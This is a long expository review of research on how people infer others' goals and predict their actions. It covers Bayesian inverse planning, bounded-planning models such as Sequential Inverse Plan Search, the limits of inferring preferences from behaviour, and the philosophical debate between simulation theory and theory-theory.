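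Gershman and Goodman varied whether people answered a simpler question before or after a harder one. People's answers to the simpler question helped predict their answers to the harder one when the simpler question came first, with a correlation of 0.28, but there was no significant relationship when it came second. A second experiment measured speed and found that seeing the simpler question first sped people up more on the harder question than on a similar question where they had nothing to reuse.

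In the first experiment, people's average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct probabilities. From the averages alone, a researcher could have concluded that people apply Bayes' rule afresh to each question. The evidence of reuse came from the order of the questions, the differences between individuals and the response times, none of which affects a correlation between a model and average ratings. The individual correlation of 0.28 is weak, and predicting who will take a bribe in this task involves no planning. Still, the experiment shows how a researcher can detect different processes behind answers that look the same.

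People may also learn a general mapping from questions to answers, rather than storing particular results. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that this mapping adapts to the questions a person usually meets, and so produces systematic errors on unusual ones. People sometimes give too little weight to new evidence and sometimes too little to what they knew before, and the researchers found they could control which error people made by changing the mix of questions. The mix should not affect someone who works out each answer from Bayes' rule alone.

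An observer could use Bayes' rule without planning if she looked up the route probabilities in a stored table, as in the wall-and-gap example. If she had learned to map paths directly to goals, she would need neither a planner nor Bayes' rule when she gave her answer. Evidence about whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule therefore does not settle whether they plan.

### Data that could favour run-time planning

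To test whether observers plan, researchers need situations in which a planner and a stored approximation would give different answers, or take different amounts of time to reach the same answer. Xue and Rahnev recommend a similar strategy for testing whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule. They suggest a simple visual judgment with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, because two models that agree in a few conditions are unlikely to agree in all 64. Studies of people's confidence in such judgments have tended to favour models in which confidence follows the strength of the evidence, without using Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, but the findings show that researchers can test whether people use a particular algorithm, and that the results can count against the Bayesian one.

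Blokpoel's analysis implies that people should become slow or inaccurate when an agent has many goals at once and no single explanation stands out. This would be evidence that they search through combinations of goals, but the search could still rely on stored policies. A more direct test of planning would be to lengthen the agent's best route while keeping the goals the same and the map equally easy to read.

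A sharper test would be to train two groups on different kinds of maze, with equally common goals and equally efficient agents, and then have both predict an agent's route through the same new maze. Their training should make little difference if they plan from the new map. If they rely on a learned mapping instead, each group's errors should be biased towards the routes that were common in its own training, just as the errors in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment depended on the mix of questions. Gershman and Goodman's method would be harder to interpret here, because an observer who predicted a route more quickly after predicting part of it would be reusing an answer that she might have found by planning.

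The maze and food-truck experiments do not provide this kind of evidence, because Baker and colleagues did not test whether training or the difficulty of planning affected how long people took. The best existing argument for computation at run time is that people judge agents well in unfamiliar settings, which a fixed table of familiar scenes could not explain. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites many experiments in which adults, children and infants made quick and flexible judgments about agents in settings they had never seen, without extensive training.

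But decades of watching people walk round obstacles could have taught an adult a mapping general enough to cover most of the small mazes psychologists draw, including ones she has never seen. The commuter experiment by Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues leaves a similar doubt, since the shorter route was visible on the map. These results support the view that observers work something out from the layout in front of them, but do not establish that they do so by comparing the agent's possible actions.

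## Observer models with limited or sampled planning

The standard maze model works out the best move in every square, for every candidate goal, before the agent takes a step. If observers did the same, predicting somebody's route would take far more work than choosing one's own. Researchers have reduced this work in two ways. One is to assume that the agent plans only a little at a time, which leaves the observer less planning to reproduce. The other is to have the observer consider only some of the possible explanations for the agent's actions.

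Some models combine agents who plan imperfectly with an observer who samples possible explanations, but others have only one of these features. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents who give in to temptation, but its program works through every combination on a grid of possible preferences, beliefs and biases. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016), 29 people watched workers collect items in a warehouse and inferred which items the workers had orders to fetch. The modelled workers take nearly the shortest route, and the modelled observer finds likely orders by random sampling. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with people's answers, compared with 0.644 for the best alternative. This supports the view that people expect efficiency, but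 not that they see others as limited planners. It is also poor evidence that people consider only a few explanations, since the program used 5,000 rounds of sampling.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limit both the agent and the observer. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

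1. If the agent's existing plan covers its present situation, it carries on without new planning.
2. Otherwise it draws a search budget at random, which is the number of states it will examine. In the main tests the budget averaged 38 states.
3. It searches for a route with a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each state s a score, f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. This agent chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it sometimes follows a worse lead, and more often when γ is high.
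4. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it chose and follows that path.

The agent carries out its plans without random slips, so its mistakes come from its planning. In a maze with locked doors, for example, the heuristic h might be the distance to a gem, ignoring the doors. An agent with a small search budget may then walk up to a door before discovering that it needs a key.

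The observer keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a plan. When the agent moves, the observer extends any plan that has run out by running the agent's limited search, and leaves the other plans unchanged. The observer then multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the observation if that guess were right. The probability of a goal is the combined weight of the guesses with that goal, divided by the total weight of all guesses.

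If most of the weight is on a few guesses, the observer resamples. It draws a new set of guesses in proportion to their weights, which duplicates likely guesses and removes unlikely ones. It can also try a goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan that starts where an old guess went wrong. This can bring back a goal that the observer dropped too early.

### Three steps in a corridor

In this invented example, a yellow gem lies in the open, six squares east of the agent along a corridor. A blue gem is just behind a locked door two squares to the east, and the only key is one square to the west. The observer starts with four equally weighted guesses:

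| Guess | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | East along the corridor |
| 2 | Yellow | East along the corridor |
| 3 | Blue | East to the door, overlooking the key |
| 4 | Blue | West for the key, then east to the door |

To keep the arithmetic simple, she multiplies a guess's weight by 0.95 if it puts the agent in the square where she sees it, and by 0.05 otherwise.

**The agent steps east.** The first three guesses now each have a weight of 0.95, and the fourth has 0.05. The probability of yellow is 1.90/2.90, or 0.66.

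**The agent steps east again.** The weights become 0.9025 for the first three guesses and 0.0025 for the fourth, and the probability of yellow rises slightly to 0.67. Suppose the observer now resamples, drawing guesses 1 and 2 once each and guess 3 twice. All four draws have equal weight, so the probability of yellow falls to 0.50. This fall comes from chance in the resampling rather than from anything the agent did, and chance matters less in a larger collection of guesses.

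**The agent turns back and steps west.** The yellow plans already covered this step, but the plans for both copies of guess 3 ended at the door, so the observer had to search again for each copy. One search produced a plan to go back for the key. The other had a smaller budget and found nothing better than waiting at the door. Only the first plan predicted the westward step, so the probability of blue is now (0.95 + 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.15), or 0.91.

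An observer who assumes softmax choice changes her mind more slowly. If β = 1 and the agent can only move east or west, each step east multiplies the odds of yellow over blue by about 7.4, and each step west divides them by 7.4. After two steps east, yellow has a probability of 0.98. One step back reduces it to 0.88, and two steps back to 0.50. Blue doesn't reach 0.88 until the agent arrives at the key. Under the softmax model, the two steps towards the door are two separate unlikely choices, whereas SIPS can explain them with one oversight.

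### Backtracking, failure and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this difference in mazes with three gems and keys that each opened one door. In one maze, the agent picked up a key, walked past a second, unlocked a door and then went back for the second key, which it needed to reach the blue gem. SIPS initially rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switched to blue when the agent turned back. The baseline, a softmax model that computed its values in advance, still gave yellow a high probability after the turn, even when the researchers included the paths it would later interpret in its planning.

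In a pilot study, eight people judged ten such paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. On the backtracking path, the average human judgment correlated at 0.99 with SIPS and 0.80 with the baseline. Over all ten paths, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51. The sample was small, and the gap would probably be narrower for everyday behaviour because the researchers designed many of the paths to contain mistakes.

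The baseline did even worse when an agent wasted its only key and could no longer reach any gem. Its probabilities stopped changing, with the wrong gem rated most likely. SIPS identified the right gem, because a short search can produce a plan that leads towards a gem but cannot reach it.

The researchers also measured accuracy and speed on four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step. In Block Words, the agent spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, and in intrusion detection, it attacks computer servers.

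| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax baseline | Baseline given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The taxi task has only 125 states, so planning for all of them took little computation and gave better answers. On two of the larger tasks, the ordinary baseline performed at chance because its values had not converged after 250,000 updates. The running times come from programs in different languages on different computers, but the amount of search also differed greatly. On the doors-and-keys task, SIPS visited about 2,100 states.

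SIPS had an advantage in these tests because its own model of the agent had generated the inefficient paths. On paths from five human players, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time with the doors and keys and 73 per cent in Block Words. A method that found the best plan for every goal at every step took up to 30 times as long and could not account for irreversible failures. When agents planned perfectly, however, that method was always right by three-quarters of the way through the path, while SIPS was right in 67 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Limited planning therefore saves computation and helps with certain mistakes, but it is somewhat less accurate when the agent plans well.

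### Mistakes, temptation and habit

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake to the SIPS agent. It may confuse its goal with a similar one, or do something it did not intend. In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent use up a key on the first of two doors to a red gem, which left it unable to open the second. As soon as it opened the first door, they became confident that it wanted the red gem. The full model also gave the red gem a high probability at that point, but a softmax model raised the probability of the yellow gem, the only one within reach without a key. In the second experiment, 27 people saw an agent spell "paer" with blocks and concluded that it meant "pear". The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which the agent could have reached in fewer moves.

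The full model had the highest overall correlation with people's judgments in both experiments (0.87 and 0.86), but simpler models did slightly better on unintended actions. In the block task, the softmax model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two. A limited planner seems necessary mainly to explain judgments about mistakes that last longer or cannot be undone.

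Alanqary and colleagues averaged ten runs of the model, each with 300 or 500 guesses. The model's good fit is therefore evidence that people expect others to plan imperfectly, but not that each person considers only a few explanations. People also seem able to notice a mistake without knowing exactly what went wrong. In the block task, 70 per cent of participants noticed when the agent had made a mistake, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20 per cent of the time.

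Some departures from good planning are systematic. Evans and colleagues model hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. In an invented example, k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18. From three steps away, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5. The café is two steps further on and worth 18/6 = 3, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 18/3 = 6, so the person goes in. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

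In one set of examples, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. In an experiment, 120 people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the first kind of route, and avoiding temptation as the best for the second. They had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café, so they had reason to see the doughnut as a lapse.

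People also recognise behaviour that involves no planning. The evidence for this was weak in the commuter experiments by Gershman and colleagues, where the number of earlier trips made no significant difference once the instructions no longer mentioned habit. The effect was much stronger in a story about a new employee who learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (certainly anticlockwise) to 100 (certainly clockwise). Their average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, but 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In a follow-up with anticlockwise knobs at home, the average was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first.

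An observer can predict that a man will turn a doorknob the wrong way if she knows which way he usually turns one, without comparing the consequences of turning it each way. She still has to judge whether he will act from habit or stop to think, and people's predictions changed sensibly with signs of habit or deliberation.

### How much the agent computed

Softmax noise cannot represent the difficulty of finding a good plan. Two mazes may have equally short routes to the exit, one obvious and the other hidden among many turns. A softmax agent does equally well in both, because its choices depend only on each action's true value. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead infer how long an agent searched before it acted.

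Their method relies on search algorithms that can stop at any point and return the best answer so far. A 20-step search also produces the answers for all the shorter searches, so an observer can compare 20 possible budgets with little more computation than the longest search requires. In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. The researchers had generated the agents from their own model, so the result shows that the method can recover search budgets, but not that people have them.

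They also inferred search budgets from human chess games. The budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure how much players think. But modelling search improved prediction only slightly. A network trained to imitate human moves, without any search, predicted 42.1% of moves correctly. Adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.6%, and inferring the budget raised it to 44.2%. Chess players certainly plan, but a stored mapping from positions to moves predicted them almost as well as a model that searched.

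### Cues that propose goals

SIPS chooses from a given list of goals, but observers usually have to think of the possible goals themselves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the 2024 paper on open-ended goals, addresses this with a version of Block Words in which the agent may be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 of these words.

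After each move, the model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses letter statistics to propose a few words that would complete the letters already stacked. It then runs a limited planner for each word to check whether the agent's moves make sense. For example, if the agent has stacked "ink" and a loose P is on the table, the model might propose "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, letter statistics alone would still suggest "pink", but the agent would have to take the T off before finishing the word. If each transfer of a block counts as one step, this detour adds two steps, so with β = 1 placing the T is only 0.14 times as likely as finishing the word.

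The researchers compared the models with guesses from 100 people, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and did best when it kept only two guesses. A model that considered every word scored 0.31, and one that used only the letter cues scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human sample overlapped by 0.44.

These overall differences are small, but in scenes where a move ruled out a tempting word, both people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the cues alone. The version with two guesses also came closest to matching how much people's answers varied. This is better evidence of a limited observer than a correlation with average ratings, because a model that considers every word gives the same answer each time.

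The researchers' exclusions may have favoured the combined model, though. They left out 139 of 800 responses because the people who gave them added guesses but never removed any, which the researchers took as a failure to follow the instructions. Someone who thinks of words from cues without checking them against the agent's moves might respond the same way.

### Odd goals or bad planning

Once a model allows for planning flaws, it can explain an action by an unusual goal or by a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine which explanation is correct. They model a person as a planner p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A second planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). A man who goes back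 for his umbrella may want to stay dry and plan well, or he may want to get soaked and always choose the action that serves this wish worst. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer would not show which is correct.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. A "planner" that ignores all rewards and produces the man's behaviour is probably simpler than a realistic account of his goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that gives the description. This length depends on the programming language, so they claim the result only for reasonable languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

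The usual reply is that observers start with assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They argue that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone, because people often agree about who is being irrational. The models above include such assumptions. The SIPS agent searches towards its goal, and the agents of Evans and colleagues may be ignorant or easily tempted but do not systematically choose what they like least. Some behaviour is still ambiguous under these assumptions. For example, an agent that takes a long route past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed may have been avoiding doughnuts or hoping for noodles, and the model gives some probability to each explanation.

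An observer can do better in a narrower setting. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers a person who makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and whose only unknown preference is how they weigh one kind of error against the other. It proves that an observer can identify this preference exactly, even if the person decides imperfectly, and that greater uncertainty makes this easier. The result limits the objection but does not refute it, because the setting already excludes most of the alternatives that Armstrong and Mindermann consider.

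The objection is more serious for learning what people want than for predicting what they will do. An observer who attributes the reversed goals and planner to the man at the door will misjudge what he wants but still correctly predict what he does with his umbrella. Perfect prediction therefore wouldn't show that an observer had found the right goals, or even separated goals from planning.

### Affordable planning and actual planning

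These models weaken the argument that run-time planning would take too long. An observer who considers two goals and searches briefly for each could plausibly plan while watching. This makes planning feasible in tasks far larger than the original mazes, but it does not remove every difficulty raised by tractability theory, since people may have many goals at once.

Whether people actually plan is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from the block scenes where people rejected words that the cues suggested. They must have considered how the agent's move would affect its chances of finishing the word. But someone who has often stacked things could have learned that people don't cover a piece they are about to use. The same study's model fit slightly worse when it reproduced the agent's search with A* instead of a less informed method. The researchers suggest that people may not model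 the details of others' searches.

Planning and storage can mix within one model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the treasure game in which players decide whether to watch another character. The model simulated the character's future moves with A*, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. When the researchers added two wizards to one map, people watched for an average of 7.0 steps instead of 2.9, much as the model did.

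The 2026 model by Ying and colleagues replaced the earlier inference method with one derived from SIPS. It limited the observer but assumed that the other character planned almost perfectly. The researchers computed the probabilities of the character's goals and beliefs in advance for every path, and the model looked them up while deciding whether to keep watching. It matched people closely using these stored probabilities.

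SIPS suggests a more direct test. It plans again only when a guessed plan runs out or the agent departs from it. If people work this way, they should take longer to predict the next move when the agent reaches a door than when it is halfway along a corridor, even if both moves are equally predictable. An observer who answers from a learned mapping would have no reason to slow down at the door, if the two scenes were equally familiar and easy to read.

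## Simulation theory: predicting others with one's own decision-making

An observer who works out another person's plan, even a few steps ahead, needs a planner. According to simulation theory, she can use the decision-making that produces her own actions. Predicting others would then involve planning, at least in situations where she would plan if the decision were hers.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced modern simulation theory in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's place, with the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and expects the opponent to make it.

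### Deciding without acting

Suppose somebody has borrowed the umbrella of the man at the street door without telling him, and his colleague knows this. To predict what he will do by simulation, she goes through four steps:

1. She takes on his beliefs and desires in pretence. She pretends to want to get home dry and to believe that the umbrella is in his office, and keeps her own knowledge of the loan out of it.
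2. She feeds these pretended states into her own decision-making, which compares walking out with going back.
3. She runs it "off-line", disconnected from the systems that would make her stand up and walk.
4. She reads the output, which is to go back for the umbrella, and attributes that decision to him.

The prediction is usually right if his decision-making resembles hers and the pretended states are close to his real ones. She doesn't need to know how decision-making works. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare her to an engineer who puts a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel instead of calculating its behaviour from aerodynamic theory. They add that the whole process may be unconscious, so she notices only the prediction.

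Gordon began with how people predict their own behavior. In a 1986 passage quoted in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994), he imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself what to do now. He pretends only that there are footsteps. His dread of intruders is real, as is his belief that such a sound would be unlikely without one. To predict another person, he would do the same but adjust for relevant differences between that person and himself.

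The three philosophers disagree about how the observer identifies the result of her simulation and what simulation can predict. In Goldman's 2006 version, the observer detects her pretended decision by introspection, classifies it, and judges that the other person will decide the same way. Gordon thinks she can find out what the man believes without introspection, by staying in his role and asking whether the umbrella is in the office. Heal limits simulation to steps that make rational sense. An observer can use it to predict that someone who wants sushi, and believes a certain restaurant takes orders by phone, will call that restaurant. But to predict how a drug will affect him, she needs information about the drug.

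Theory-theorists think the colleague relies instead on a body of knowledge about minds, most of it unconscious, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. One of its laws might be that, other things being equal, people who want an outcome and believe an action will bring it about will decide on that action. Some think children work out such laws from evidence, as scientists do, while others think the core of this knowledge is innate.

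Such a law does not identify the best action, and neither does the principle that agents take the shortest way. An observer who applies it may compare the alternatives, as a planner does, or rely on a stored rule. Simulation doesn't guarantee planning either. If the colleague would go back for an umbrella purely from habit, her decision-making would also produce that habitual answer when she used it to predict someone else. The two theories differ on whether she predicts others with the system that makes her own decisions, so evidence for either one does not settle whether she plans.

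### From actions back to goals

To explain a past action, a simulator has to guess the motive and check the guess. Stich and Nichols adapt an example from Gordon in which a stranger walks up to a woman in a restaurant and speaks to her in a foreign language. She looks for beliefs and desires that would lead her to do the same. He may want to ask her something and think that she speaks only that language, or he may want to impress her or make her laugh. Any of these would explain what he did, so she uses what she knows about him to choose. If he seems dour, he is probably not joking. If several explanations remain, Gordon and Goldman suggest that she prefers those that come naturally to her and may never consider the rest.

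This generate-and-test procedure closely resembles inverse planning. The motives are the hypotheses, the diner's decision-making tests whether each would produce the action, and her sense of what is plausible acts as the prior. But a single simulated decision shows only that a motive could lead to the action, whereas Bayes' rule requires the probability that it would. If her decisions vary between runs, she could estimate that probability by repeating the simulation.

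Suppose she simulates her own decision ten times with each motive (the figures are invented). She speaks the foreign language in 9 runs when she imagines wanting to ask a question, and in 3 when she imagines wanting to impress someone. If she initially gives these motives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying by the simulated frequencies gives 0.54 and 0.12, so the probability that he has a question rises to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. She had to simulate 20 decisions to compare two motives.

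In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon adopts inverse planning and argues that people invert their own planning, not a theory of planning. He argues by analogy with vision that if the brain recovers a scene by reversing the physical process that forms images, it should understand an action by reversing the process that produces actions. But the analogy does not favour inverting one's own planning over inverting a theory of planning. The physical process that forms images happens outside the head, so the brain cannot reuse it and needs some model of it. Observers do have their own planner, which is a reason to expect them to reuse it, but that reason is independent of the analogy with vision.

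Gordon also thinks the observer starts by feeding her own beliefs and desires into her planner, and changes them only when they don't fit the other person. If she sees a puddle in a man's path, she expects him to step round it as she would, unless he is looking at his phone and may not have seen it. Her own beliefs are a good first guess about other people's, but she has to be able to change them to understand anyone who differs from her.

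Gordon acknowledges that the rule "people avoid puddles" would give the same prediction. But he knows of no rule for whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race will go round a puddle or through it. He says he settles this by projecting his own competing desires and considering whether the race is a practice run or the real thing. The example makes it plausible that people compare desires while making a prediction, though someone who has watched a lot of athletics might just remember what sprinters do.

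### The economy argument

Simulation theorists often argue that their account is the cheaper one. Anyone who can plan already has the machinery, so the brain does not need to acquire and store a separate theory of how people decide. This argument has four premises:

- The observer has a decision-making system that works from beliefs and desires.
- The system can run on pretended beliefs and desires without causing action.
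- Other people's systems are similar enough for the answers to be right.
- Reusing the system costs less than storing a theory.

Adults clearly have such a system, but infants are a harder case. The six-month-olds Liu and Spelke tested expected a ball to jump efficiently, although they could not yet walk or jump. They had therefore never planned a jump themselves, but they could have used a more general ability to compare how much effort actions take.

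Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, accept that a simulator needs no stored information about how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision-making system. But they point out that she needs a special mechanism to feed that system pretended inputs and disconnect its output from action. A theory-theorist has to account for the stored information but can assume that ordinary reasoning applies it, so neither theory is simpler on this count.

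Goldman replies that people need the off-line mechanism anyway. A driver whose friends are still choosing a restaurant can work out how she would get to one of the restaurants without having decided to go there. Stich and Nichols answer that she may be using a theory to predict her own behaviour. They add that she may instead just be thinking about the best route, without pretending anything, as an engineer thinks about the best way to build a bridge.

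The engineer comparison is a fair objection to pretence, but accepting it still leaves an observer with much of what she would need for planning. The driver compares routes to a goal she has not adopted, and she could do the same for someone else's goal. The example does not show that she can plan from beliefs she rejects, because she uses her own knowledge of the roads throughout. To predict what a driver who doesn't know that a bridge has closed will do, she would have to plan with a map she knows is wrong. Her own knowledge might affect the prediction, which is why simulation theorists expect egocentric errors. In *Without pretense*, Tooming (2015) questions whether the experimental results require pretended beliefs, and whether pretended desires are a separate kind of state from real ones.

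People are only roughly alike, so a simulator also needs to know how others differ from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone predicting an acquaintance's vote. One candidate seems obviously better to her, but she remembers things the acquaintance has said, and perhaps how he dresses and what he eats, and tries to imagine voting as a person like that. This requires some idea of how tastes and opinions go together, which looks like a piece of theory. Many researchers now accept hybrid accounts that combine simulation and theory.

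Finally, reusing one's own decision-making saves storage but may require more computation, because a simulator has to run it for every motive she considers. Gordon also thinks people probably simulate others while planning their own actions, since otherwise they would have to stop what they were doing whenever they tried to understand someone. If one system does both, the two tasks will sometimes compete for it.

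On the other hand, a complete theory would have to be very large. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, points out that ordinary decisions depend on background knowledge in ways researchers have struggled to capture in an explicit theory. Theory-theorists have to suppose that people have tacitly known such a theory since childhood. The economy argument is therefore strongest for unfamiliar decisions, where stored rules would have to cover too much, and gives little reason to expect planning when a familiar rule would do. It also concerns which method would be most economical, and people may not use that method.

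### When a theory has the shape of a planner

Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that an observer resembles other people in a way she doesn't resemble a bridge, so she can run the same process in her own mind without a theory of how it works.

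Davies identifies a subtler threat from the idea of tacit knowledge. On his account, a person tacitly knows a theory if her mind has a separate component for each of its principles, and these components produce her conclusions in the same pattern as the principles imply them. If she lost one component, for example, she would lose all the conclusions that depend on it.

Off-line decision-making might meet this definition. The colleague imagines "I believe the umbrella is in the office" and "I want to stay dry", and concludes "I intend to go back". If her steps match those of a proof in a psychological theory, then she tacitly knows the theory and the two accounts are no longer distinct. Davies suggests that she instead imagine that the umbrella is in the office, without imagining anything about beliefs. Her reasoning is then about umbrellas and rain, so it does not embody a theory about minds.

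Heal does not think this removes the threat. She imagines that she could unhook her own heart, make it work as hard as it would climbing three flights of stairs, and conclude that another person's heart would speed up to 120 beats a minute. The size and muscle of her heart would affect her answers just as the principles of a good physiological theory would. By Davies's definition, she would have a tacit theory of hearts because she had a heart she could test. The same applies to an unhooked mind, since the observer starts with a thought about what someone believes and ends with one about what he will do, whatever she imagines in between.

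In 1992, Stich and Nichols proposed to settle the matter by counting theory-theory as true only if people store the information outside their own decision-making system. Heal doubts that much of philosophical importance depends on where the information is stored, and treats the dispute as one about abilities. In her view, the ability to think about other people's thoughts extends the ability to think about the things those thoughts concern. An observer may know in general that beliefs and desires lead to action. But to find out what a particular set of beliefs and desires will lead to, the observer has to entertain them and think through their implications.

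The collapse worry matters less for whether predicting agents requires a planner. If a tacit theory has the same causal structure as a process that compares actions by their consequences, then it also makes that comparison and is a planner, whether we call it theory or simulation. Its location determines only whether the observer predicts others with the planner they use for their own decisions or with a second one.

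Heal's version comes closest to making planning necessary, because an observer who predicts a planner in a new case would have to solve the planner's problem herself. Heal proposes this but does not claim to have proved it. She contrasts thinking a problem through with applying a humanly knowable theory. A learned mapping from situations to actions is neither, so her argument does not rule out an observer who predicts with such a mapping.

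### Several processes under one name

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, argue that "simulation" covers so many different processes that it isn't useful to ask whether simulation theory is true. Suppose Stich wants to predict what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. Stich can do the sum himself, get 1,368, and expect Nichols to get the same. They call this actual-situation simulation and readily agree that people do it. It involves no pretence, because Stich is actually in the same situation as Nichols.

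Their 1995 paper describes another process, in which an observer reasons from premises she does not accept. For example, Sven might believe that all Italians like pasta and have just learned that Maria is Italian. An observer who doubts that all Italians like pasta can still work out that Sven will conclude that Maria likes it. Stich and Nichols took no position on whether people do this by running their own reasoning on pretended premises or by using a theory of reasoning. They were deeply sceptical that people predict actions by feeding pretended beliefs and desires into their own decision-making. They also insisted that evidence for one of these processes does not support the others.

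In the maze experiments, an observer who can see the whole maze can find the shortest way to goal A by solving the maze, much as Stich does the sum. She would use her own planner but would not need to pretend to be the alien. People could therefore plan in order to predict others even if Stich and Nichols are right about pretence. The food-truck scenes are harder because the observer knows what is in the far parking spot before the student does. To predict him by planning, she has to plan from his beliefs rather than her own.

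### Inverting the observer's own plans

Baker and colleagues considered their 2009 maze models compatible with both accounts, although they had set out partly to formalise an intuitive theory of mind and Saxe had published an argument against simulation in 2005. They suggested that future work could distinguish the accounts by measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting and testing whether inverting those plans predicts how they interpret other people. In the wall-and-gap example, suppose two observers walk through the maze many times. On the way to A, both go round the wall 73 per cent of the time. On the way to B, one goes round only 5 per cent of the time, while the other dislikes narrow gaps and goes round half the time. Both then see an agent go round the wall. If the goals are equally likely and each observer inverts her own policy, the first should give A a probability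 of 0.94, as in the original example, and the second only 0.73/(0.73 + 0.5), or 0.59. If they instead rely on a shared theory of how people walk through mazes, their answers should be about the same.

The 2009 experiments could not make this comparison, because they recorded how people judged the alien but not how those people would have moved in its place. The 2017 food-truck experiments also compared people's judgments with a model's plans rather than with people's own plans.

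A positive result would be ambiguous, because people may build their theory of others partly from watching themselves, and an observer who avoids gaps might believe that everybody does. The test would be more informative if it used habits that observers do not know they have. Stich and Nichols argue that ignorance about how minds work should make predictions worse if people rely on a theory, but should not matter if they simulate. An unnoticed habit should therefore affect a simulator's predictions, but not those of someone applying a theory that leaves it out. A negative result would not refute Gordon's version, since an observer might have adjusted for watching an alien.

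### Signals of other people's values

Neuroscientists have looked for more direct evidence by recording brain activity while one individual watches or predicts another's choices. In *Learning to simulate others' decisions*, Suzuki and colleagues (2012) scanned people while they learned which options paid best and while they predicted the choices of another learner. Part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is involved in valuing options, responded to the difference between expected and actual rewards in both tasks. Other prefrontal areas responded when the other person's choice was unexpected. People needed this second signal too, since simulating the other person's rewards did not fully explain how they learned to predict.

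In *An agent independent axis for executed and modeled choice in medial prefrontal cortex*, Nicolle and colleagues (2012) had people choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, either for themselves or for a partner. One prefrontal region tracked the values that guided the current choice, and a neighbouring region tracked the values of the person they were not choosing for. When people switched from choosing for themselves to choosing for the partner, the regions swapped roles. This is evidence against a fixed region for other people's values, but it also suggests that the brain can model two sets of preferences at the same time.

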